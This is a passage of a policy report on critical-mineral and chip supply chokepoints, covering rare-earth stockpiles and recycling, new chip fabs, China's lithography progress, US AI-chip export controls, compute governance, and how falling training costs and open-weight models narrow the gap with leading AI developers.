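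Getting heavy rare earths is a bigger problem for MP than price. Dysprosium makes up only about 0.03% of the rare earths at Mountain Pass, so even an expanded mine would yield less than 20 tonnes a year. Kannan and colleagues estimate that MP's planned annual output of 10,000 tonnes of high-performance magnets could need 50 to 1,000 tonnes of heavy rare earths. MP expected to start commercial production of dysprosium and terbium in the last quarter of 2026, but it will have to buy material from other mines or recover it from old magnets.

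The guarantee also puts MP's American competitors at a disadvantage, because they have to sell at the market price. The IEA suggests competitive tenders, in which companies bid for support and the government can choose the cheapest offer. Tenders would work better with several serious bidders, but in 2025 the United States had only one rare-earth mine.

### Stockpiles

The IEA puts the net cost of stockpiling 11 high-risk materials at less than $900 million a year for all countries outside the dominant supplier. This figure excludes the purchase price because, as the IEA's *2025 was the year when the risks of highly concentrated critical minerals* explains, the owner recovers most of it when it sells the stock. Suppose a government borrows $100 million at 4% to buy magnets, pays $2 million a year to store them, and sells them after five years for $90 million. It pays $20 million in interest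 and $10 million for storage, and loses $10 million on the sale. The net cost averages $8 million a year, but the government still had to borrow $100 million at the start.

Six months of gallium imports would cost the IEA's member countries only about $800,000 in total, and six months of magnets almost $90 million. Gallium comes in a standard form, although it has to be stored below about 30°C to keep it from melting. Magnets are harder to stockpile because a motor maker can rarely use one made for another company's motor. The IEA therefore thinks companies should usually hold the magnets they need, perhaps with public money, while governments hold materials such as oxides. But an oxide stockpile is of little use to a country without plants that can turn the oxides into magnets.

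How long a stock lasts depends on how much supply is still arriving:

months of cover = stock / (monthly use − monthly supply from elsewhere)

A stockpile equal to a year's imports would last 12 months after a complete cutoff, or 24 months if half the usual shipments continued. That would have been ample for the licensing delays of 2025, but not for the wait for MP's second magnet plant, which the company announced in July 2025 and plans to start up in late 2028.

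Building up a stock can itself cause a shortage. CETEx, a research centre at the London School of Economics, found that if countries' announced programmes bought 180 days of imports, the purchases would exceed 10% of a year's world supply for every product it studied except nickel. In CETEx's *Global coordination is the only way to manage intensifying competition for minerals*, its minerals lead, Hugh Miller, blames uncoordinated buying rather than stockpiling itself, and the centre proposes that the International Energy Agency coordinate the purchases. Even then, China could refuse to license exports to a buyer it suspects of stockpiling.

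Governments sometimes also want a stockpile to support prices for new mines. That takes far more material. An American stockpile large enough to influence the market could cost more than six times as much as one for defence alone, according to an estimate in *Five Key Decisions to Revitalize US Critical Mineral Stockpiles* (Moerenhout, Vazir and Patrahau, 2025), a report for Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy.

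### Recycling, substitutes and joint buying

Recycling could reduce the need for newly mined rare earths by up to 35% by 2050, according to the IEA. It can't contribute much sooner, because most of the magnets it would draw on are still in use. Demand for magnet rare earths has doubled since 2015. If it kept doubling every ten years and products lasted 15 years, recycling every old magnet would meet only about 35% of demand. In practice, recyclers would fail to recover many of the small magnets in phones and speakers.

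Most recycled material today is waste from magnet factories, so most of it is in China. Europe should have more old magnets to recycle, since the IEA expects it to produce half of the world's magnet scrap from wind turbines by 2030. But Europe would need its own metal and magnet plants to use this material. Apple's arrangement with MP avoids this problem, because MP will recycle the material at Mountain Pass and make new magnets from it in Texas, with deliveries due to begin in 2027.

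Manufacturers can also use less of the scarce metals, as Japanese companies did after 2010. Several companies have announced strong magnets with little or no dysprosium, but Kannan and colleagues expect manufacturers to take several years to adopt them on a large scale. BMW and Renault already sell electric cars whose motors use copper coils instead of permanent magnets. These motors don't depend on rare earths, but they are somewhat larger and less efficient. A carmaker also has to design the car around such a motor, so it can't switch within a month of running out of magnets.

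Joint buying could secure the early orders that lenders want before financing a refinery. If a refinery needs orders for 5,000 tonnes a year and its largest customers use only 500 each, ten of them could sign together to get it built. Each would still be tempted to leave the group and buy cheaper Chinese metal while the others paid for the refinery, so the IEA suggests combining joint purchases with tax credits or rules that require some non-Chinese supply. This approach would suit standard oxides better than magnets, for the same reason that oxides are easier to stockpile.

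### New chip factories in the United States, Japan and Europe

Subsidised factories in the United States are already making advanced chips. TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020 and began volume production of 4-nanometre chips there in late 2024. By then the American government had awarded it $6.6 billion in grants for its Arizona plants, out of $39 billion that Congress set aside in 2022 for chip factories. In October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC presented the first Arizona-made wafer of Blackwell chips, the family of AI chips that includes the B200. Such wafers still had to go to Taiwan for CoWoS packaging, so the Arizona plant could not replace Taiwan as a source of finished accelerators. Intel also makes its newest processors in Arizona, mainly for laptops.

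TSMC and its Japanese partners started volume production at Kumamoto, Japan's main new chip plant, in December 2024, about three years after announcing the project. The plant makes mature and somewhat more advanced chips for products such as cars and cameras, using processes from 28 down to 12 nanometres. Rapidus, a government-backed Japanese company, made its first 2-nanometre test transistors in July 2025 and was aiming for volume production in 2027.

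Europe is further behind. TSMC and three European chipmakers are building a plant in Dresden with the same range of processes as the Kumamoto plant. They planned to start production in late 2027. Intel cancelled a more advanced plant in Magdeburg in 2025. That year the European Court of Auditors forecast that the European Union would have 11.7% of the world chip market in 2030, well short of its 20% goal.

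TSMC's plants abroad spread chip production across more countries but not across more companies. They protect customers better against a blockade of Taiwan than against a fault in TSMC's processes, and they still need lithography machines from ASML.

### China's chips and chipmaking machines

*A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) reports that China's most advanced process in large-scale use was 7 nanometres in June 2026. TSMC began production at that level in 2018 and has since reached 2 nanometres. SMIC, China's largest foundry, makes its 7-nanometre chips with imported deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, the older kind. Good public figures for its output are scarce. An American official estimated in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, but the official was defending export controls, and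 the estimate is now old.

In memory, sales are a better measure of new suppliers' progress than announcements. CXMT, the leading Chinese maker, sells ordinary DRAM in volume, but companies outside the big three together had only 13% of DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Huawei said in 2025 that its next AI chips would use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) of its own design, but any Chinese output was too small to show up in HBM market shares in the second quarter of 2026.

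In the most important recent news, a state-backed company in Shanghai reportedly began mass-producing immersion DUV lithography machines in July 2026. These machines place a layer of water above the wafer to focus the light more sharply. ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, names SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT as the first customers, with deliveries due in 2026. The machines print 28-nanometre-class features in one exposure, and chipmakers can reach 7 nanometres with several exposures.

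Low and colleagues had argued a month earlier that forecasts for large-scale commercial use of Chinese machines capable of 7-nanometre production should start from the mid-2030s. ChinaTechNews.com presents this news as an embarrassment for them, but a first batch isn't large-scale use, so it doesn't contradict their forecast. Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, describes the programme as moving towards limited commercial deployment. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, gives a target of five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, or about 45 a year.

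Five machines a year would hardly affect China's chip industry as a whole, but they could matter for AI chips. If each machine exposes 100 wafers an hour for 6,000 hours a year, and an advanced wafer needs 50 exposures, five machines could process 60,000 wafers a year. With 20 good processor dies per wafer, that would be 1.2 million dies. These inputs are guesses, and a first-generation machine might spend much of its time under repair. Still, the news is a good reason to put more weight on dates before the mid-2030s, at least for production on the scale AI chips need.

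Chinese extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines are much further off. WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) reports that Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, has confirmed that China is developing them, and James notes that a prototype exists but has made no chips. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt light source in October 2026. ASML's machines had about 250 watts when chipmakers began using them in mass production. A wafer needs a fixed dose of light, so the Chinese source would take about 17 times as long to expose one if the rest of the machine were as good as ASML's.

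Langdao Silex promises to commercialise the source in three to five years. Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a viable EUV machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspects that such announcements are partly meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless. Low and colleagues start from ASML's history. ASML shipped its first EUV machines in 2006, and mass production with them began in 2019. If China also took 13 years, counting from 2026, it would reach mass production in 2039. It could be faster because it knows which design works and has generous state funding, or slower because it has to replace many of the roughly 5,100 suppliers from which ASML could buy parts.

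### Do restrictions speed up substitution?

When a country restricts exports, its rivals' suppliers gain customers they would not otherwise have. A Chinese fab that can buy from ASML has little reason to risk its wafers on an untested domestic machine, and a toolmaker can't improve its machines much without a fab that uses them every day. Similarly, carmakers took little interest in expensive non-Chinese rare-earth magnets until China restricted exports of its own.

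But much of the effort began before the restrictions. China set up its national chip fund in 2014 and published self-sufficiency targets in 2015, before the United States first pushed the Netherlands to block an EUV sale to China in 2019. The new American refineries that helped reduce China's share of rare-earth refining in 2025 must have been under construction before China introduced its controls that April. The controls are more likely to have led to MP's guaranteed price and second magnet plant, since the government agreed to both in the following months.

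Comparing restricted products with similar unrestricted ones can help separate the two effects. If Chinese suppliers' share of their home market rises from 5% to 25% for a restricted tool, and from 15% to 25% for a similar unrestricted one, the restriction might explain 10 of the 20 percentage points. Alfaro and colleagues made this kind of comparison for the rare-earth restrictions of 2010.

For chip tools, this method can underestimate how much restrictions encourage substitution. One reason is that governments tend to restrict the tools that are hardest to copy. Another is that Chinese fabs may also replace unrestricted American tools because they fear the next round of controls, and the comparison would not count this as an effect of the restrictions. Construction plans from before a restriction would help, because they show when a company already meant to finish a project. Fabs' purchase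 records would also help, because they could show whether fabs placed trial orders with domestic toolmakers soon after a new rule.

The evidence so far suggests that restrictions increase spending on substitutes and demand for them, but that how soon the substitutes arrive depends largely on how hard they are to make. James finds that Chinese toolmakers have done much better in etching and deposition than in lithography, even though the West has restricted EUV lithography machines for longer than almost any other chipmaking tool.

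### How long would each replacement take?

The estimates below measure somewhat different things. A first plant may replace only a small part of the lost supply, and several of the dates are companies' own targets, which often slip.

| Chokepoint | Estimated time or date | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Diode approved for one car part, if another maker has spare capacity | Months to a year | Reuters |
| Missing production step for simple chips | Most of a year or longer | Yicai Global, on Nexperia |
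| First dysprosium and terbium from an existing rare-earth plant | About a year and a half, in small amounts | Kannan and colleagues; Griffin |
| More memory from existing makers | About three years from the start of the shortage | IDC |
| One large new magnet plant | More than three years | Kannan and colleagues; Griffin |
| Advanced fab in a new country, built by TSMC | About four and a half years | TSMC's announcements on Arizona |
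| All Chinese magnets used abroad | After 2035 on current plans | IEA |
| Immersion DUV machines, made in China at scale | Mid-2030s, possibly earlier | Low and colleagues |
| EUV machines, made in China at scale | Late 2030s | Low and colleagues |

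## How does concentrated chip supply let governments control AI?

China may need until the late 2030s to produce, at scale, its own extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which are used to make the most advanced chips. Until then, the United States and a few allies can largely decide who gets these chips, and so who can train and run the largest AI models. Researchers use the term compute governance for overseeing or limiting AI through the chips it needs.

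### Why control chips rather than software?

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make the best-known case for this approach in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Building a large model takes data, algorithms, skilled people and compute, and they argue that compute is the easiest of these for a government to control.

Compute is easy to detect because a large training run needs thousands of chips, usually in one place. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, even without cooling. Satellite images can reveal a data center that large, although an owner could build one underground. The images also don't show what the chips are computing.

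Compute is also easy to withhold. Whoever has a chip can stop other people from using it, while anyone can easily copy a published algorithm. The American government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Officials can also measure compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, but they have no comparable measure of a research team's talent. Finally, only a few companies can supply advanced chips or the machines that make them.

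A government could use these properties to find out who is training large models, direct chips towards uses it favours, and cut off developers who break its rules. Sastry and colleagues say that concentrated supply strengthens the other three properties, but some need it much more than others. Suppose companies in a dozen countries made advanced chips:

| Aim | What a government could still do |
|---|---|
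| Detect large data centres | Most of what it can do now, since they would still need land, power and cooling |
| Count compute | Measure the chips it found, but not check the total against a few sellers' records |
| Withhold chips from a user | Order a data centre under its authority to lock the user out |
| Withhold chips from a country | Very little, because the country could buy elsewhere |

Governments could therefore still oversee AI at home after the chokepoints are gone. A rule requiring companies to report large computing clusters works wherever the chips come from, whereas keeping chips out of another country requires influence over nearly every supplier. An American executive order of October 2023 imposed such a reporting rule, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

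### How American chip controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need an export licence and who gets one. It sorts them mainly by total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits

An Nvidia H200 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. It works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP, so a chipmaker cannot lower a chip's TPP by choosing a different precision.

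The October 2022 rules restricted chips that had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers versions of its best chips with slower connections. A year later, BIS dropped the connection test and added one for performance relative to the chip's area. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had about 15% of the H200's TPP but plenty of fast memory, so it was well suited to running already trained models. Chipmakers can design for any published threshold, so officials have to keep revising it.

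Controls on chipmaking tools take longer to work. Withholding only chips would give Chinese companies more reason to make their own, so the United States also restricts the machines they would need. The Netherlands and Japan, home to several of the main toolmakers, adopted similar controls in 2023. Chinese fabs can still make fairly advanced chips without EUV machines, but more slowly and with more faults.

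Much of the supply chain lies outside the United States. TSMC makes most of Nvidia's processors in Taiwan, so a rule that covered only shipments from American ports would miss them. The foreign direct product rule lets the United States claim authority over nearly any advanced chip, because all advanced fabs use some American software or machines. The US government can also stop TSMC from making chips that a Chinese company has designed. Since 2025, foundries have had to presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a restricted data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise.

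Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that these rules assume that, after a chip is sold, someone can check who is using it, notice if it is shipped on to another country, and stop Chinese companies from renting the same computing power online. The rules provide no way to do this, which is why some researchers want to build monitoring into the chips.

### From the first ban to licensed sales

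| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad limits on AI chips and chipmaking tools for China |
| October 2023 | Stricter chip thresholds, and licences for more countries |
| December 2024 | Limits on high-bandwidth memory and more tools |
| January 2025 | A worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule |
| April–July 2025 | A halt to H20 sales, then a reversal |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200 and similar chips |
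| November 2026 | Licences for data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies |

The AI Diffusion Rule was the most ambitious of these measures. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, it was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to countries and companies that accepted security conditions. Chip companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. Policy on the H20 changed even faster. The administration halted sales in April and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (2025).

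In January 2026 BIS stopped refusing licences by default for somewhat better chips. The limits are a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes a second (Federal Register, 2026). The H200 is within these limits, but Nvidia's newer B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, exceeds both. An exporter must show that American customers will not wait longer for their chips, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. Exporters may sell China at most half as many units of a product as are sold to users in the United States.

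The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that BIS received applications to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and approved sales of more than 879,000. Some were for Alibaba and Tencent, which the American defence department lists as Chinese military companies. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

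*U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the records, which cover December 2025 to May 2026, list the chips as approved but not shipped. In July, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). By then Beijing was limiting imports too. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first H200s for ByteDance and Tencent arrived in August under China's own case-by-case import licences. The US was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland.

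Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 aims to stop them from using foreign data centres to get around the limits on shipments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence for chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide a total of more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. Linked data centres count as one. Those already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

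Twelve million TPP is about 760 H200s. At 40% of full speed, they would need more than seven months to perform the 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP that Epoch AI estimates was used to train Kimi K2.5, a leading Chinese model from January 2026. They would need about seven years to match Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5. The threshold is therefore high enough for ordinary business use and small training runs, but too low for training the largest models.

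The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there. It also formally ends most of the AI Diffusion Rule but keeps the worldwide reach of the controls on foreign-made chips.

Congress may restrict chip exports further. In November lawmakers were pressing for at least four chip-export bills after a spying scandal, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reported on 4 December that congressional leaders had agreed to add three such measures to the annual defence bill. One would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips, such as the B200, to China for at least 18 months. BIS already refuses such sales by default, so the ban would mainly stop a president from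 offering Blackwell chips in a trade deal.

### Have the controls kept compute from China?

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's leading AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and their share had been falling. Five American companies owned more than 70%. Google alone owned about a quarter, equivalent to about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Chinese companies would therefore have had the equivalent of a little over a million. If all 879,000 approved chips were as powerful as the H200 and reached their buyers, they would nearly double Chinese companies' computing capacity.

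Epoch AI's estimate leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Published estimates of smuggling are very uncertain, but they suggest that tens of thousands of chips or more enter China this way each year. Even 200,000 smuggled H100s would raise China's share of world compute by only about one percentage point, though they would increase the compute that Chinese companies own by almost a fifth. Epoch AI doubts that smuggling could supply the millions of chips needed to catch up with the big American cloud companies. Senators asked Nvidia's chief executive about the numbers on 3 December 2026, but McGuire (2026) finds in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that questions remain unanswered.

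The controls may not be the main reason for China's small share. European companies could buy almost any chip they could afford, yet they also own far less compute than American ones. The applications to BIS are better evidence that the controls limit Chinese companies, because the 3.4 million chips requested were about three times as many as those companies owned. Some applications may overlap or exceed what the buyers needed, but the unmet demand is probably still large.

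Chinese developers have complained about the chip shortage. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. DeepSeek's December 2025 technical report on its V3.2 model attributes the model's narrower knowledge of the world to its having less training compute than closed rivals. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers took up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research. These statements deserve some weight because developers have a motive to hide weaknesses from customers, though they may also want to blame those weaknesses on chips.

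By 2026, American rules were no longer the only limit on China's chip supply. Beijing was also holding back chips that Washington had approved, presumably to keep customers for Chinese chipmakers. Epoch AI finds that after official Nvidia exports paused, Huawei overtook Nvidia, at least on paper, as the main source of new AI computing power in China.

### Why is the gap between models so small?

Chinese models are much closer to the best American ones than one might expect from a 5% share of compute. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and which mostly come from China, have trailed the leading closed models by an average of four months. The Chinese model Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch's index of model capability, compared with 150 for GPT-5, which came out almost six months earlier. Kimi K2.5 used about a tenth as much training compute,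 although the estimate for GPT-5 is speculative.

This alone does not show that the controls failed. Catching up takes less compute than leading, because developers can use published methods and train their models on stronger models' answers. The gap in months therefore depends partly on how fast ideas spread, which chip controls barely affect. Chinese companies also legally bought many good chips before each tightening of the rules. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on Nvidia chips with slower connections between them, which were legal to sell to China until October 2023.

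Nobody knows how large the gap would have been without controls. The controls account for all four months if Chinese developers would otherwise have caught up, and for none of it if they would have been four months behind anyway. The controls may even have pushed developers to use their chips more efficiently.

A capability score also doesn't measure how many copies of a model a country can run. If American and Chinese companies had equally good models that needed the same hardware, the five big American companies could run about 14 times as many copies on the compute they owned at the end of 2025. That would matter a great deal for work that can be split among many AI agents, including AI research.

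How well the controls work depends on their purpose. They seem to have done little to keep a given level of AI capability out of China for long, which is a serious weakness if even one copy of a system that capable is dangerous. There is considerably better evidence that they limit how much AI Chinese companies can train and run.

### Can China make enforcement too costly?

The country that controls chips also needs refined minerals. Akimitsu points out that competition authorities cannot break up the most concentrated parts of the AI supply chain, because they are in foreign countries or state hands. Governments fight over them with export controls and industrial policy instead, and China can answer a chip control with a mineral control. Enforcing a control makes sense for a government only if

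B > C + p × R

where B is the expected benefit, C the direct cost (such as lost chip sales), R the damage from retaliation and p its probability. Suppose B is 10, C is 3 and R is 12. If retaliation has a 50% chance, the expected cost is 9 and enforcement is worthwhile. At 75% the cost is 12, and it isn't. China can therefore weaken a control without cutting off any minerals, as long as Washington believes it might. On 17 November 2026, two days before the data-centre rule took effect, its Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

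China's retaliation can be effective without affecting AI. Data centres would keep running without new magnets, but some car factories would stop within weeks. Chip controls work more slowly because Chinese companies can keep using the chips they already own. China's threat is therefore probably stronger in a dispute that lasts a few months, while the American threat grows over several years as Chinese developers fall behind rivals who can keep buying newer chips.

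In the 2025 truce, the United States suspended its month-old affiliates rule, which is the strongest evidence that bargaining over export controls weakens them. If the US government is willing to trade its controls for magnets or soybean sales, they are a poor way to limit a dangerous technology, because a developer can hope to wait for them to be lifted.

But mutual dependence gives both sides a reason to hold back. When China retaliates, it loses export sales and encourages foreign buyers to pay for refineries elsewhere. The truce suspended the broadest rules on both sides but left narrower ones in place, and the American data-centre rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Fear of retaliation seems to have limited how far each government goes, but it hasn't stopped either from using controls.

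The same dependence could support an agreement on AI. Ansari mentions a proposal by the researcher Haydn Belfield for a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty gives countries without nuclear weapons access to civilian nuclear technology if they promise not to acquire weapons and accept inspections. A chip agreement could similarly offer advanced chips to countries that accepted checks on how they used them. The United States could stop supplying chips if China broke the agreement, and China could stop supplying minerals if the United States did, so neither would have to rely on the other's goodwill.

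Governments can use chip supply to secure inspections only if supply depends on compliance. A country that expects to lose its chips whatever it does has no reason to accept inspections. It must also want the chips enough to accept the conditions. Beijing's reluctance to import the H200 suggests that it values its own chip industry more than access to second-best American products. It might accept more conditions in exchange for Blackwell chips, but Congress is close to ruling that out.

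The case for restraint is therefore stronger than the case for an agreement. The truce dealt with trade, and the Shenzhen meeting left the main disputes over AI chips unresolved. An agreement may also be harder to reach later. Sastry and colleagues warn that denying China chips encourages it to build a separate supply chain, which would make the two countries less dependent on each other and weaken the ability to govern AI through compute.

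## Does cheaper and more widespread computing undo that control?

Chip controls can weaken even if no new chipmaker appears, because developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computing. In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a program that could sort photographs from ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5. If large AI models became cheaper at that rate, a model that takes 10,000 accelerators to train today would take the equivalent of 50 in four years. To stop a developer from training it, a government would then have to keep the developer from getting even those 50.

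### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, use such figures to build a simple model of who gets new AI capabilities and when. A developer's money buys computing operations, and the operations produce an AI model with a certain performance:

performance = f<sub>a</sub>(f<sub>h</sub>(investment))

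Hardware price performance is the number of operations a dollar buys, and algorithmic efficiency is how much performance an AI model gets from those operations. Both improve over time, and Pilz and colleagues call their combination compute efficiency. They define performance as something directly measurable, such as accuracy on a test. A capability is something the model can do in the world, such as write working software, and it can appear suddenly after a small gain in performance.

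Higher efficiency lets more people train a model of a given performance (the access effect) and lets everyone get more performance for the same money (the performance effect). Suppose training a model that finds serious software flaws costs $1 billion today, and efficiency improves tenfold a year. Only the largest companies can afford it now. A firm with $100 million can do it next year, and a university group with $1 million can do it in three years. But by then, a company that still spends $1 billion can do training that would cost $1 trillion today, so its model will probably have capabilities that the university group's model lacks.

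The leaders lose this advantage if extra performance stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so nobody gains much from spending more on them. But where rivals compete directly, as in financial trading, even a small lead can be worth a great deal.

By the same reasoning, the largest investors will usually encounter dangerous capabilities first, and others will reach them later. In the meantime, the leaders can use their models for defence, for instance by finding and fixing software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues doubt this will work everywhere. In biology, even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker model.

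The basic model assumes that everyone's spending stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from new methods, and that people can use only AI models they have trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues relax all three assumptions later in the paper. The largest companies have raised their spending much faster than others and increasingly keep their methods secret, which widens their lead. But smaller developers can pay to use a leader's AI model, download one whose weights are public, or steal one. The basic model also leaves out shortages of training data, which could hold back anyone with plenty of chips but too little good text.

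### How fast do training requirements fall?

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. If a capability takes C FLOP today, then after t years

compute needed = C / 6<sup>t</sup>

A capability that takes 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP now would therefore take 10<sup>25</sup> / 216, or about 5 × 10<sup>22</sup>, in three years. If the chips run at 40% of full speed, reaching it with 90 days of training takes about 3,200 H100s today and would take 15 then.

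Other published rates are lower. Pilz and colleagues cite one estimate that the computing needed to train an image classifier to a given level of performance fell 97.7% between 2012 and 2019, and another that it halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that it halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

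| Estimate | Annual fall | FLOP needed in three years | H100s for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 640 |
| Image classifiers, 2012–2022 | 2.5-fold | 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 200 |
| Language models, Ho and colleagues | 2.8-fold | 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 140 |
| Epoch AI | 6-fold | 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 15 |

At $30,000 each, 15 H100s cost $450,000, which a small start-up could raise, while 640 cost about $19 million. The choice of rate therefore largely determines how large a shipment a smuggler would need.

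Small developers may gain less than these rates suggest. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested many of the past decade's improvements in small experiments and could explain only a small part of the gains others had measured. Most of the rest seemed to come from methods that save more compute in larger training runs. If that is right, progress has been much slower for a developer with 15 chips than for one with 15,000.

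The leaders also keep buying chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that additions of AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If a leader's training runs grew at the same rate, a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP today would become one of 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in three years. With sixfold annual efficiency gains, the later run would be equivalent to one about 3,400 times the size of today's.

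The rate also gives a rough estimate of how long a smaller developer has to wait to match what a leader can do today:

years of delay = ln(leader's compute / follower's compute) / ln(annual fall)

If shared efficiency gains cut the compute needed sixfold each year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would take about 1.3 years to catch up with the leader's current model. But Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 in less than six months, with roughly a tenth of GPT-5's estimated compute. One case doesn't prove much, but it suggests that followers catch up faster than they could through shared efficiency gains alone.

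### How far behind is a home user?

Most people never train a model and only need to run one. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single Nvidia RTX 5090, a top gaming graphics card that cost less than $2,500, could run open-weight models as good as the world's best models from 6 to 12 months earlier.

The lag was 6.3 months on a composite index, just over 7 months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to optimise small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in ordinary use may be somewhat longer than the test scores suggest. On LM Arena, however, the small models were improving faster than the leading models.

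The card's 32 gigabytes of memory limit the size of the model it can run. A compressed model needs about 0.54 bytes per parameter, plus space for the conversation and for the software that runs the model. Epoch AI puts the limit at about 40 billion parameters for a conversation of 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Models that reason at length often produce 20,000 tokens, which take more than twice as much memory as 8,000 and reduce the limit to about 25 billion parameters.

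At the end of October 2026, this was still the latest measurement for home hardware in *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running list of its findings. If the lag has stayed the same, a home user in December 2026 can run something like the best models of late 2025 to mid-2026. The lag may have grown, though, because the memory shortage has made home hardware more expensive and the best open-weight models have become far too large for a gaming card. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Shen (2026), *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*. At 0.54 bytes per parameter, it would need about 1,500 gigabytes of memory, as much as 47 gaming cards have. Eight Nvidia B200s would barely hold it and would cost about $240,000.

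### How far behind are open-weight models of any size?

A company or university that can afford such a server is closer to the leaders than a home user is. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for early 2026, slightly longer than the about three months it found in October 2025.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a newer figure, based on a progress index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a closed model that was 64 days old when its weights were released on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because it grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

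In cybersecurity the lag seems to be longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared models on Epoch AI's index of cyber skills in October 2026. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

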